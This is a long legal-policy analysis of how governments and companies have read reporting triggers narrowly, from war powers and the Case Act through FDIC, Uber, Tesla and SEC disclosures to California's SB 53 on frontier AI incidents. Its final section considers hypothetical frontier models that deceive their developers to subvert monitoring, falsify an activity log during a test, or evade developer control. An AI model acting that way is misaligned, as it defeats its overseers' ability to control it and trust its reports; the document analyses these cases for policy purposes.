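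Congress enacted section 1550 in response to a 2017 ambush in Niger that killed four US soldiers and surprised many legislators, who seemed not to know that US forces were fighting there. According to Crisis Group's *Analyzing Previously Undisclosed Use of Force Reports* (2023), the first report was due in June 2020, but the Trump administration never filed one, and neither did the Biden administration in its first year. In March 2022, about 800 days after the law took effect, the Pentagon delivered three overdue reports in one document, immediately before officials were to testify at a House hearing on war authorisations. It promised to file on time in future, but by September 2023 it had apparently filed nothing more.

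The reports were also incomplete. Congress had ordered the executive to name, in unclassified form, every organisation it had used force against. For Afghanistan, the Pentagon named al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State, then added "certain other terrorist or insurgent groups" affiliated with the first two. The rest went into a classified annex. A cover note described some of the information as "properly classified" but cited no law allowing the Pentagon to depart from the statute. Trump had signalled this objection when he signed the act, saying the provision might interfere with the president's control over protected information.

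Two administrations ignored the date the law set, and the Pentagon disregarded part of the required format. These failures did not depend on a narrow reading of the law.

Secrecy also weakens section 1543a. The executive branch can determine in advance that Congress's 2001 authorisation covers a group, and say so in a classified part of the section 1549 report. Later attacks on that group then need no 48-hour report, and the public cannot check the determination. Under the statute's text, a president who neglects the section 1549 report should lose this exclusion, though that may not happen in practice.

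### Agreements that do not count as agreements

In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began to uncover military assistance and base agreements that presidents had made with foreign governments without telling Congress. In response, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 (the Case Act) required the secretary of state to send Congress every "international agreement" other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect.

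International lawyers generally use "agreement" only for legally binding promises. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that a 1978 amendment let the secretary of state determine which arrangements counted as agreements that had to be reported. The State Department's rules then excluded non-binding commitments, arrangements that lacked "precision and specificity", and "minor or trivial undertakings", even when written in legal language.

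The department's current rules, in the eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, still make the parties' intention the main test. Calling a document a "memorandum of understanding" does not keep it from Congress if the parties meant it to be binding. But the officials who would owe the report also negotiate the document, and they can choose to make it non-binding. For example, a binding promise by the United States to pay another country to detain deported migrants is an international agreement. If both governments instead write that they "intend" to cooperate, and mean no more than that, the original Case Act does not apply.

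This narrowing comes more from the law's wording than from a narrow reading of it, since it is hard to argue that Congress meant to treat a document as a legal agreement when neither side did. Governments also have ordinary reasons to use non-binding documents, which they can conclude quickly and leave easily. Duncan Hollis, a law professor formerly of the State Department's treaty office, cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as probably the best-known example of the problem. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026) credits research by fellow law professors Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith with leading Congress to act.

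In December 2022 Congress extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments", with effect from September 2023. As the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) sets out, such an instrument must involve a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign entity. It can then qualify in either of two ways:

- it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on US foreign policy; or
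- the chair or the senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee or the House Foreign Affairs Committee writes to the secretary of state about it.

Congress exempted non-binding instruments from reporting if they are made under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. Some legal scholars suspect that this exempts a considerable number of instruments. The gap is odd in a law prompted by secret military deals, although binding military agreements must still be reported.

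The State Department implemented the amendment in a rule that the Federal Register (2023) published in October. Its fairly generous list of seven factors that may show a significant impact includes whether an instrument addresses a major new policy, affects the rights of people in the United States, has a budgetary effect, or interests Congress or the public. The rule also says that the department usually won't submit instruments from the regular work of bodies such as the United Nations and the G20, or general summaries of meetings between senior officials, if they become public within 30 days. Routine information-sharing for law enforcement does not by itself make an instrument significant.

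The first version of the rule added that "no single criterion or factor by itself is determinative". An official could have taken this to mean that an instrument needed several factors to qualify. In December 2023 the department deleted the phrase, saying in the Federal Register's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023) that it had included the words in error. No public comment had asked for the change. It was unusual for an office that owed reports to correct its own wording to avoid a narrow reading.

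The department was less careful about who decides. Its treaty lawyers determine whether an arrangement counts as a binding international agreement, but the bureau or agency responsible for a non-binding instrument initially decides whether that instrument is significant. The treaty office may discuss that decision with the bureau or agency.

Congress also ordered its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check compliance every three years for nine years. The first audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), covers October 2023 to March 2025, when the State Department reported 311 agreements and instruments. Hollis notes that 88 of them were non-binding, so the old trigger term would not have covered them.

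Reports were often late. GAO found that 90 of the 311 missed at least one deadline, by an average of 2.3 monthly reporting cycles. Congress did not learn of one agreement, concluded on 4 November 2024, until the end of the following March. The department reported 25% of the newly covered instruments late, compared with 30% of binding agreements. It met the 120-day publication deadline for an estimated 78% of the instruments it had to publish, compared with 38% of the binding agreements.

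The audit can't show how many documents the department should have reported. Each month the treaty office asks other offices to reply only if they have a qualifying instrument, so an office that does not reply may have nothing to report or may not have looked. The law also gave the State Department 270 days from enactment to set up a channel for its employees to flag missing reports. GAO found that the department still had not done so by May 2026.

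The law also requires a detailed description of the legal authority for each instrument. The department supplied the same paragraph for all of them, citing the president's general constitutional power over foreign affairs. It didn't ask for the information in its monthly request to other offices.

One case is better evidence that the amendment changed what Congress receives. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for the text of an arrangement under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States. The secretary of state included the diplomatic notes in the May report. The request made the arrangement reportable whether or not officials considered it significant. Democrats were in the minority on the committee, but the request didn't need a vote.

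The requirement to publish has also helped get a dispute into court. In March 2026 the publisher of the legal website Lawfare sued the State Department over missing documents. *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (Wilczynski, 2026) summarises the case. On 31 August the court refused to dismiss most of the claims. It held that the publisher had standing because it alleged that it could not obtain texts that a law required the department to publish. The Congressional Research Service points out that courts have often denied standing in foreign policy cases. Some courts would also require proof that the missing information caused further harm, so other judges might decide the point differently.

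Hollis thinks compliance has worsened since the audit period ended in March 2025. GAO has not yet audited the months since then, and his article appeared in Lawfare, whose publisher is suing over the same conduct. The administration did publish a statement of legal authority for its non-binding Islamabad memorandum with Iran, signed on 17 June 2026.

### Who decides what is urgent

Intelligence employees who want to report wrongdoing to Congress often can't do so without disclosing secrets. A 2010 law lets them take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general of the intelligence community, an internal watchdog. In 2019 the inspector general had 14 days to decide whether a complaint appeared credible and, if it did, sent it to the director of national intelligence. The director was then required to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

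The definition of "urgent concern" included a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law that involved classified information and related to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the director's responsibility and authority.

On 12 August 2019 an employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president by phone to investigate Joe Biden, a possible election rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director on 26 August. The director's general counsel asked OLC whether the director had to forward it, and OLC answered on 3 September that he did not.

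In *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) argued that an "intelligence activity" is something the intelligence agencies do, such as collecting or analysing foreign intelligence. It reasoned that the president does not belong to the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence operation. The inspector general's job, it said, is "to watch the watchers", not to investigate foreign threats or everyone whose conduct appears in a classified document. OLC said the complaint belonged with the Justice Department, which had already received it.

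Atkinson had reasoned from the director's duties. The director leads the agencies that protect the country from foreign interference, and an order signed by Trump required the director to assess such interference after each federal election. On this view, a president who sought a foreign government's help in an election affected an activity within the director's authority. Such conduct could also expose the official to counterintelligence risks.

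OLC had a respectable textual argument. It cited several statutes and a long-standing executive order that used "intelligence activities" to mean work by intelligence agencies. It also accepted that an outsider's conduct could qualify, for instance if the person conspired with an intelligence officer or defrauded an agency. Atkinson's reading required more steps to connect the director's general responsibilities to the president's telephone call.

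OLC's assumption that the director could reconsider whether a complaint was an urgent concern was weaker. Congress had told the inspector general to assess the complaint and the director to pass it on. OLC replied that the whole procedure applied only to a true urgent concern, so a complaint outside the definition triggered no duty at any stage. That reading would let a director stop any complaint by disagreeing with the inspector general about its subject.

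In October, the inspectors general of other agencies objected jointly through their council that the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had undermined Atkinson's independence and misunderstood who was responsible for what, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). OLC (2019) replied on 25 October that its conclusion followed from the law's "plain language". By then the argument no longer affected this complaint, which had reached Congress in late September after news of it became public.

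Congress changed the law twice in 2022, according to the U.S. Code. In March it gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. In December it dropped the requirement that the intelligence activity fall under the director's authority and involve classified information. The activity must instead be one "of the Federal Government" and a matter of national security.

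The March change did more to prevent a repeat. The definition still refers to "an intelligence activity", so OLC could make its main argument about the Ukraine call again. But it would have to persuade the inspector general, instead of advising the director to ignore the inspector general's answer. Trump's February 2025 order made the attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees", which might include inspectors general, since they work for the executive branch too. A court would have to decide whether the order could override the statute, but it may be hard to bring the question before one, because the statute bars judicial review of what the inspector general and the director do with a complaint.

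Four days after the December amendment, Congress re-enacted the parallel provision for inspectors general at individual intelligence agencies, using its text from October 2021. As a result, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* gives the "sole authority" clause only in an editorial note, and readers must consult a separate transitional provision to see how the clause applies.

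The next public dispute was about delay. In May 2025 an employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence. On 2 February 2026 it reached the eight senior legislators who receive the most sensitive intelligence. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard of withholding it for eight months on the pretext of a legal review, and her office denied this (Klepper, 2026, *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*). Two senior Democrats wrote in a letter that the inspector general gave various reasons for the delay, including Gabbard's claim that her acting general counsel had not kept her informed (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

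There may have been a real security problem. Christopher Fox, by then the inspector general, called the underlying intelligence report the "most sensitive to date" in any urgent concern complaint, according to KRDO. Even so, Gabbard, the person accused, gave the final approval on 30 January, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. The legislators could read the complaint but not keep it or take notes.

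Fox also disagreed with his office's earlier treatment of the complaint as an urgent concern. AM 590 The Answer's *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* quotes his view that the same allegations would probably not meet the definition if they came to him today. He may be right about these allegations. But if the inspector general alone can decide whether allegations meet the definition, a new inspector general can change what Congress hears without an amendment or an OLC opinion.

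The president has considerable influence over who holds such posts. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general and that his administration held up funding for their council, which criticised OLC in 2019. Gabbard's office has also attacked Atkinson's original determination, accusing him in a statement of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses (ODNI, 2026).

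### A breach that was not "major"

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to notify Congress of a "major incident" within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred. Congress left the definition to the White House budget office, which issued one on 30 October 2015. One way a breach could qualify was by involving 10,000 or more records.

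That month an employee leaving the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had taken a portable drive holding personal data on more than 10,000 people. The agency's monitoring software detected the copying, but officials did not classify the breach as major. They later stressed that they had recovered the drive and that the employee seemed to have meant no harm. Neither point changes the number of records taken, though both may reduce the danger to the people affected.

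On 19 February 2016, the agency's inspector general told the agency that it should have reported the breach. The agency notified Congress a week later. In an audit that July, the inspector general concluded that the agency had reasonable grounds to call the incident major by 2 December 2015. The notice was therefore due on 9 December and arrived eleven weeks late. The inspector general also found that the notice had understated the risk.

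The agency then re-examined other breaches and reported five more as major in May 2016. The House Science Committee said the recent breaches had affected more than 160,000 people in total, and its staff accused the agency of withholding information from Congress.

The numerical threshold made this case unusually easy to check, because an inspector general with access to the files could count the records and compare the total with 10,000 without deciding what "major" meant. But the budget office could change the number without going to Congress. By January 2017 its guidance had set the threshold for breaches of personal data at 100,000 people. A repeat of the 2015 breach would probably not have been major under that test, so the agency would not have needed a narrow reading to avoid reporting it.

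### Which repairs changed behaviour

The Case Act amendment has the clearest documented effect, because Congress received 88 instruments that the old law did not cover. But the reports place little burden on presidents. Sending Congress a non-binding instrument does not cancel it or start a deadline, and the administration can meet the requirement to state its legal authority with one stock paragraph.

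Ingber predicted that government lawyers would read new war powers statutes the way they read the old ones. The evidence from these other reporting duties is mixed. The State Department read its new trigger term fairly and widened its own rule. OLC does not appear to have published a challenge to the inspector general's sole authority over urgent concerns. After these two repairs, the problems were mostly late or incomplete reports, which a broader definition does not prevent.

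Outside knowledge made a large difference. The senator who asked about El Salvador knew about the arrangement because the secretary of state had announced it. The FDIC's inspector general could inspect the breach records, and the overdue reports on the use of force appeared when officials were about to face questions at a hearing. Section 1543a is worded more strongly than any of these duties, but it provides for neither publication nor an audit, so there is no comparable evidence that it has worked.

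Congress also tried financial pressure, denying funds in 1988–89 and 2005–07 to implement agreements that were reported late under the Case Act. Hollis recalls that this was "not fun" for the State Department's lawyers but did not produce lasting oversight. He sees little other incentive to report on time, because officials build careers by negotiating agreements and gain nothing from the paperwork afterwards.

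GAO suggested a less burdensome measure, under which agencies would periodically confirm that they had reported everything or had nothing to report. The State Department rejected it, saying that making agencies attest to their own compliance would be unreasonable and perhaps unlawful, and that none of its roughly 500 other mandated reports had ever required this. GAO replied that a simple confirmation would do. An office hiding an agreement it knew about would then have to make a false written statement, whereas now it can stay silent.

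## How have companies read reporting rules narrowly?

Companies have narrowed reporting rules in the same ways as presidents, mainly by giving a trigger term a stricter meaning and deciding for themselves whether it applies. Their readings have not lasted as long, because a regulator can take a company's cars off the road or rewrite its own rule, and prosecutors can charge an executive. The longest record comes from automated driving, where companies had to report on AI systems years before any law covered general-purpose AI.

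### When is a car autonomous?

Under a 2012 California law, companies need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. Permit holders had to report accidents and, once a year, "disengagements", moments when the car's autonomous mode switched off. The rule that applied until 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered disengagements in which the technology had failed or "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take over immediately.

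The second situation left companies much discretion. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel when a cyclist swerves. The company replays the moment in a simulator and finds that the car would have braked in time. It concludes that safe operation did not require the takeover and does not report it.

In December 2016 Uber claimed that the whole set of rules did not apply to it. It began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, although 20 other companies had one. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that a permit cost only $150 but required companies to report accidents and disengagements, and suspected that Uber wanted to keep that information from the public. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, denied this. According to Fortune (2016), he called accident disclosure important for building trust but said the regulation "doesn't apply to us".

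Uber relied on the definition of an autonomous vehicle, which required a car to be able to drive with nobody physically controlling or monitoring it. Uber's cars always had a technician in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Levandowski argued that they were therefore no more autonomous than a Tesla using Autopilot.

The rest of the law counts heavily against that reading, though it is defensible on the definition alone. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, points out that the legislature described a test driver who sits behind the wheel "monitoring the safe operation of the autonomous vehicle". If a monitor's presence stopped a car from being autonomous, the provisions on testing with a driver would apply to no car. To reconcile the definition with these provisions, Smith (2021) suggests in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* that a system may be capable of driving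 unmonitored before it can do so safely, much as some children can drive a car, but not safely.

On the first day, the DMV told Uber to stop and threatened legal action, according to Fortune (2016). Uber carried on for a week, then suspended the programme on 21 December after meeting officials from the DMV and the state attorney general's office. The same day, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, KQED reported. No court ruled on the definition, and the DMV did not need a ruling because it controlled the registrations.

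Tesla's position that its software fell outside California's testing rules was harder to dismiss. The car industry grades automation on a scale that goes up to Level 5. At Level 2, a car can both steer and control its speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. From Level 3 upwards, where California's rules begin, the car does all the driving in at least some conditions. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), Tesla wrote that its Full Self-Driving software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, and that it would remain at Level 2 even after release to all customers. A DMV memo reported by Jin (2021) recorded Tesla's view that it was "firmly in L2".

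If the DMV had classified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even if a human was driving, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). The reports would have been public.

In 2016 Smith distinguished Uber's cars, which were on the road to develop the technology, from Tesla's, which were there because their owners wanted to go somewhere. Five years later Smith thought Tesla was testing too, because it had given unfinished versions to selected customers, told them to supervise constantly, and named the product after the system it hoped to build. Smith agrees that the software functions as driver assistance but argues that it is meant to become an automated driving system, and that the law covers testing during that development. Tesla still had a better textual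 case than Uber, because its description of the software as driver assistance matched what the software could do, though not the name Tesla sold it under.

The California DMV was reconsidering Tesla's classification by January 2022, but the case it later won was about advertising. It decided that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). Tesla then changed its marketing and avoided a suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*). This did not lead to crash reports and, if anything, a company that stops advertising its cars as self-driving has a stronger claim that they are Level 2.

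The DMV changed the definition in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a person monitoring the car "shall not affect" whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle, which rules out Uber's argument. The definition now includes cars "designed with the goal" of reaching Level 3 or above, which is close to Smith's test. The DMV may also use any relevant information, including media reports, to classify a car, so it need not accept the manufacturer's description. Tesla could still argue that it designs the feature it sells to stay at Level 2.

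The same rules abolished disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports offered no meaningful safety insights and that commenters had wanted to avoid over-reporting of routine events. It describes the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the old text covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. If even the regulator described its rule much more broadly than the text, companies probably did not all count the same events.

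Companies must now file monthly reports of every time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. This applies regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so the company in the cyclist example could no longer rely on its replay to avoid reporting. It could still argue that the system had not malfunctioned and that the driver was just being cautious. A separate rule on hard braking is less open to interpretation. Companies must report when a car in autonomous mode loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

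A company with no failures, collisions or hard braking to report must tell the DMV that it has none. GAO had earlier proposed a milder version of this requirement, which the State Department rejected as unreasonable.

### A federal order that leaves less to interpret

The dispute over levels became less important in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving either Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), addresses most of the arguments a company might make for reading it narrowly.

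| A company might argue | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| The system is a prototype and a safety driver was watching | A prototype is an automated driving system if the company intends the mature version to be one, with or without a safety operator |
| The software only assists the driver | Level 2 systems are covered |
| The system had switched off before the impact | It counts as engaged if it was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds |
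| Our car did not touch anything | A car is involved if it allegedly contributed to another vehicle's crash, for example by braking |
| We have not verified what happened | The clock starts when the company receives an allegation from any source, including the press |

A company must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if an airbag deploys, or if a vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle is towed away. The order requires companies to read "and" and "or" in whichever way covers more incidents. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late or false report, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

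NHTSA has narrowed the text of the order. In 2025, after speculation that the new Trump administration would repeal the order, NHTSA amended it. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the amendment as significantly easing some obligations. The deadline for reporting some crashes went from one day to five, and Level 2 crashes that result only in a tow-away no longer need to be reported. NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had no crashes, the same kind of requirement that California was about to extend. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the changes did little about under-reporting.

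In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had filed reports "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that September, lists more than 120 potentially late reports. NHTSA also said in the letter that it had received information about crashes that customers had reported to Tesla and that Tesla might never have passed on.

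Tesla does not appear to have argued that these events did not count as crashes. It attributed the late reports to a technical fault, and if that explanation is wrong, it plainly failed to comply. A narrow reading of "notice" is also possible. Some reports gave the source of Tesla's knowledge as an "Internal Data Process Review", and a company might argue that it had no notice of a crash until someone read the data on its servers. The order's definition makes that argument difficult, since notice includes information received from "any internal or external source and in any form", including vehicle reports.

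A company that does report can still keep much of the report from the public. The order lets it claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons, so NHTSA can read them but the families and other carmakers with a similar fault cannot.

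Tesla has also disclosed more than it had to. In May 2026 it withdrew its confidentiality claims for 17 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin and published the written accounts, according to Electrek. The redactions had left outsiders unable to tell whether other drivers had caused minor bumps or the software had failed badly, so a company with mostly minor bumps could benefit from publishing. The release also included some unflattering details. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes, and that one of these cars went up a kerb and into a metal fence. Popa's account from September shows that Tesla was still redacting reports about the cars it sells to the public.

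NHTSA decided in 2026 to leave the order unchanged and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency made the definition of "crash" "broad and objective" so that companies would have to make fewer subjective judgements. NHTSA expects reports of more than 9,000 crashes a year. It refused to add near misses, citing the burden, so a robotaxi that runs a red light and hits nothing still falls outside the order, even on a fair reading. The order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. If it is repealed earlier, the June 2025 federal requirements will continue to apply in California under the state's own rules.

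### Four days from a decision

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, made its rule on cyber incidents depend on a company's judgement, which NHTSA had tried to avoid in its own reporting trigger. Since December 2023, the SEC rule has required a listed company to disclose an incident within four business days of determining that it is "material". Under long-standing case law, an incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

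The clock therefore starts when the company reaches a conclusion, which it can delay. Starting the clock then makes sense because a company often doesn't know on the first day of an attack what the intruders took. The SEC foresaw that companies might stall and required them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident. As an example of unreasonable delay, it described a company deliberately postponing the meeting where a board committee would decide. AI developers have similar control when they apply rules they wrote themselves, as OpenAI does with its safety framework.

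Some companies reported quickly without conceding that the incident met the definition that required a report. UnitedHealth discovered an attack on its payments subsidiary Change Healthcare on 21 February 2024 and disclosed it the next day. The company said it had not determined that the incident was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances. The attack cost it more than $2 billion that year. The statement was defensible one day after the discovery, but investors learned little from it about the likely size of the loss.

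Microsoft had done much the same a month earlier, after Russian state hackers read some of its senior leaders' emails. It used the form for material incidents, but said that the intrusion had not materially affected its operations and that it had not determined whether its finances would suffer. By its own account, Microsoft had not yet concluded that the incident was material, which is the conclusion that triggers the duty to report. Its filing resembles presidents' letters that report "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution without admitting that the resolution requires anything.

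Microsoft had good reasons to file anyway. The rule was a month old, and nobody knew how strictly the SEC would police delay. Filing early protects a company from being accused of delay and lets it give the first account of an incident that customers may hear about regardless. It also commits the company to very little, since filing doesn't trigger a 60-day limit.

Voluntary filings can mislead investors, who may assume that every incident on the form is material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to put incidents they had not judged material under a different heading. That made the reports easier to interpret. But a company can use that heading to disclose an incident promptly without deciding whether it is material, so readers can learn little from the heading about how long the company took to decide.

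In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies for misleading investors about intrusions connected with the earlier hack of the software supplier SolarWinds. Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical although it knew that intruders had entered its systems and taken data. These disclosures predated the four-day rule, and the SEC relied on older rules against misleading statements. The cases are good evidence that companies will play down an incident in words, but they do not show how often a company decides that an incident is immaterial and files nothing, and nobody outside the companies can count those decisions.

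### A breach renamed as a bounty

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had downloaded its data and wanted money. They had records on about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. State laws required companies to notify the people affected by such a breach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator, was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and had questioned its security chief, Joe Sullivan, under oath ten days before the hackers made contact.

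Uber did not tell the drivers or the FTC. It paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewarded researchers for finding security flaws and reporting them privately. The programme normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data.

Renaming the theft as a bounty payment had some basis in the wording of breach laws, which generally cover unauthorised access or acquisition, because a bounty programme authorises outsiders to look for flaws. But these hackers took personal data without permission and then demanded payment. Sullivan later argued in court that the agreements had authorised their access after the fact. The federal appeals court rejected this argument. It is hard to see how it could have ruled otherwise, since any company could then have reclassified a data theft as authorised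 research by paying the hackers.

Uber's new chief executive disclosed the breach in November 2017, and the company paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with the states. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and the appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Prosecutors relied on the false agreements and on Sullivan's concealment of the breach from an investigation already under way. They did not charge him with missing a notification deadline. The case therefore does little to deter executives from reading a trigger term narrowly if they tell the regulator what happened and defend the reading openly.

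## What must AI developers report today, and which words trigger the duty?

California requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event, and three of them count only once harm has occurred. Congress has not passed an equivalent law. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, copies California's definition almost word for word but removes the injury requirement in two places, which would make many more events reportable. The European Union's AI Act uses a different term for reportable events, "serious incident".

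### Who owes a report in California

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, regardless of revenue.

The reporting duty covers more developers than the penalty does. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, but only from a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer with less revenue that hides an incident still breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Even a company that spends billions of dollars on training can fall below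 the revenue threshold.

Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. The act does not give the Office power to define a critical safety incident more precisely, and it does not say who determines whether an event is one. The developer therefore makes that decision first, and a court would review it only if the attorney general learned of the event and sued.

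### Four kinds of critical safety incident

An event qualifies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or copying of them, results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and harm results.
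3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A single broken finger is enough to meet the injury condition in the first and third kinds. But frontier models mostly act on other software, and when something goes wrong the usual results are stolen data, lost money and services that stop working, none of which is a bodily injury.

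Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can help design pathogens. Under the first description, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until somebody is hurt, and by then it may be unable to tell that its model was involved. Yet the legislature found that timely reports were essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", and this theft is a clear example of an emerging risk.

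This wording is narrow. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which should help the state when the meaning of a word is disputed, but they cannot ignore a requirement that somebody be injured.

The same act's whistleblower provisions, which are in the state's Labor Code, use a slightly broader definition that also counts unauthorised access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition doesn't affect what a company must report, but it helps determine which employees the provisions protect, namely those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee may therefore have the job of preventing a theft that the employer would not have to report. The act does not explain why the two definitions differ.

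The fourth kind is the only one that requires no harm, and it has the most conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so lying to a customer or an outside company does not count, and neither does openly ignoring instructions.

The exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to bring out this particular behaviour. On a fair reading, the reporting duty therefore still applies if a model falsifies its activity log during a mathematics test, because the test wasn't designed to see whether it would do so. A developer that wanted to stretch the exclusion could argue that all its safety tests are designed to provoke some kind of bad behaviour.

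The last condition leaves the most room for judgement, because the developer must decide whether the deception demonstrates a materially greater chance of a catastrophe. One developer might see a falsified log as evidence that its monitoring cannot be trusted with a dangerous model, while another might treat the falsification as an odd habit left over from training, fix it and report nothing.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

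The second and fourth kinds of incident both depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

Property can be intangible, so data and software can count, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

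- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident requirement matters because the act does not say where one incident ends and the next begins. If a model carries out ten cyberattacks that cost $200 million each, the total is $2 billion, but a developer can argue that these were ten incidents and none came close to the threshold. Reagan's lawyers counted clashes in the Persian Gulf in much the same way. The state could reply that ten attacks by one model in pursuit of one goal are a single incident, and the liberal construction clause would support that argument.

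Under the condition about human oversight, an AI developer could argue that its model's attack on a bank did not lack oversight because an employee was watching the dashboard at the time. Uber made a similar argument about the technicians in its self-driving cars. The word "meaningful" is meant to defeat this argument, but it doesn't specify how closely the employee must have been watching.

Because the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks, a developer can argue that no such risk has materialised when a model causes a disaster nobody could have foreseen. On that reading, the more surprising a disaster is, the harder it is to bring under the second description. The third description might still apply if the developer lost control of the model and somebody was hurt. The legislature is unlikely to have intended this result, but it follows from using a definition written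 for risk assessments to describe events that have already happened.

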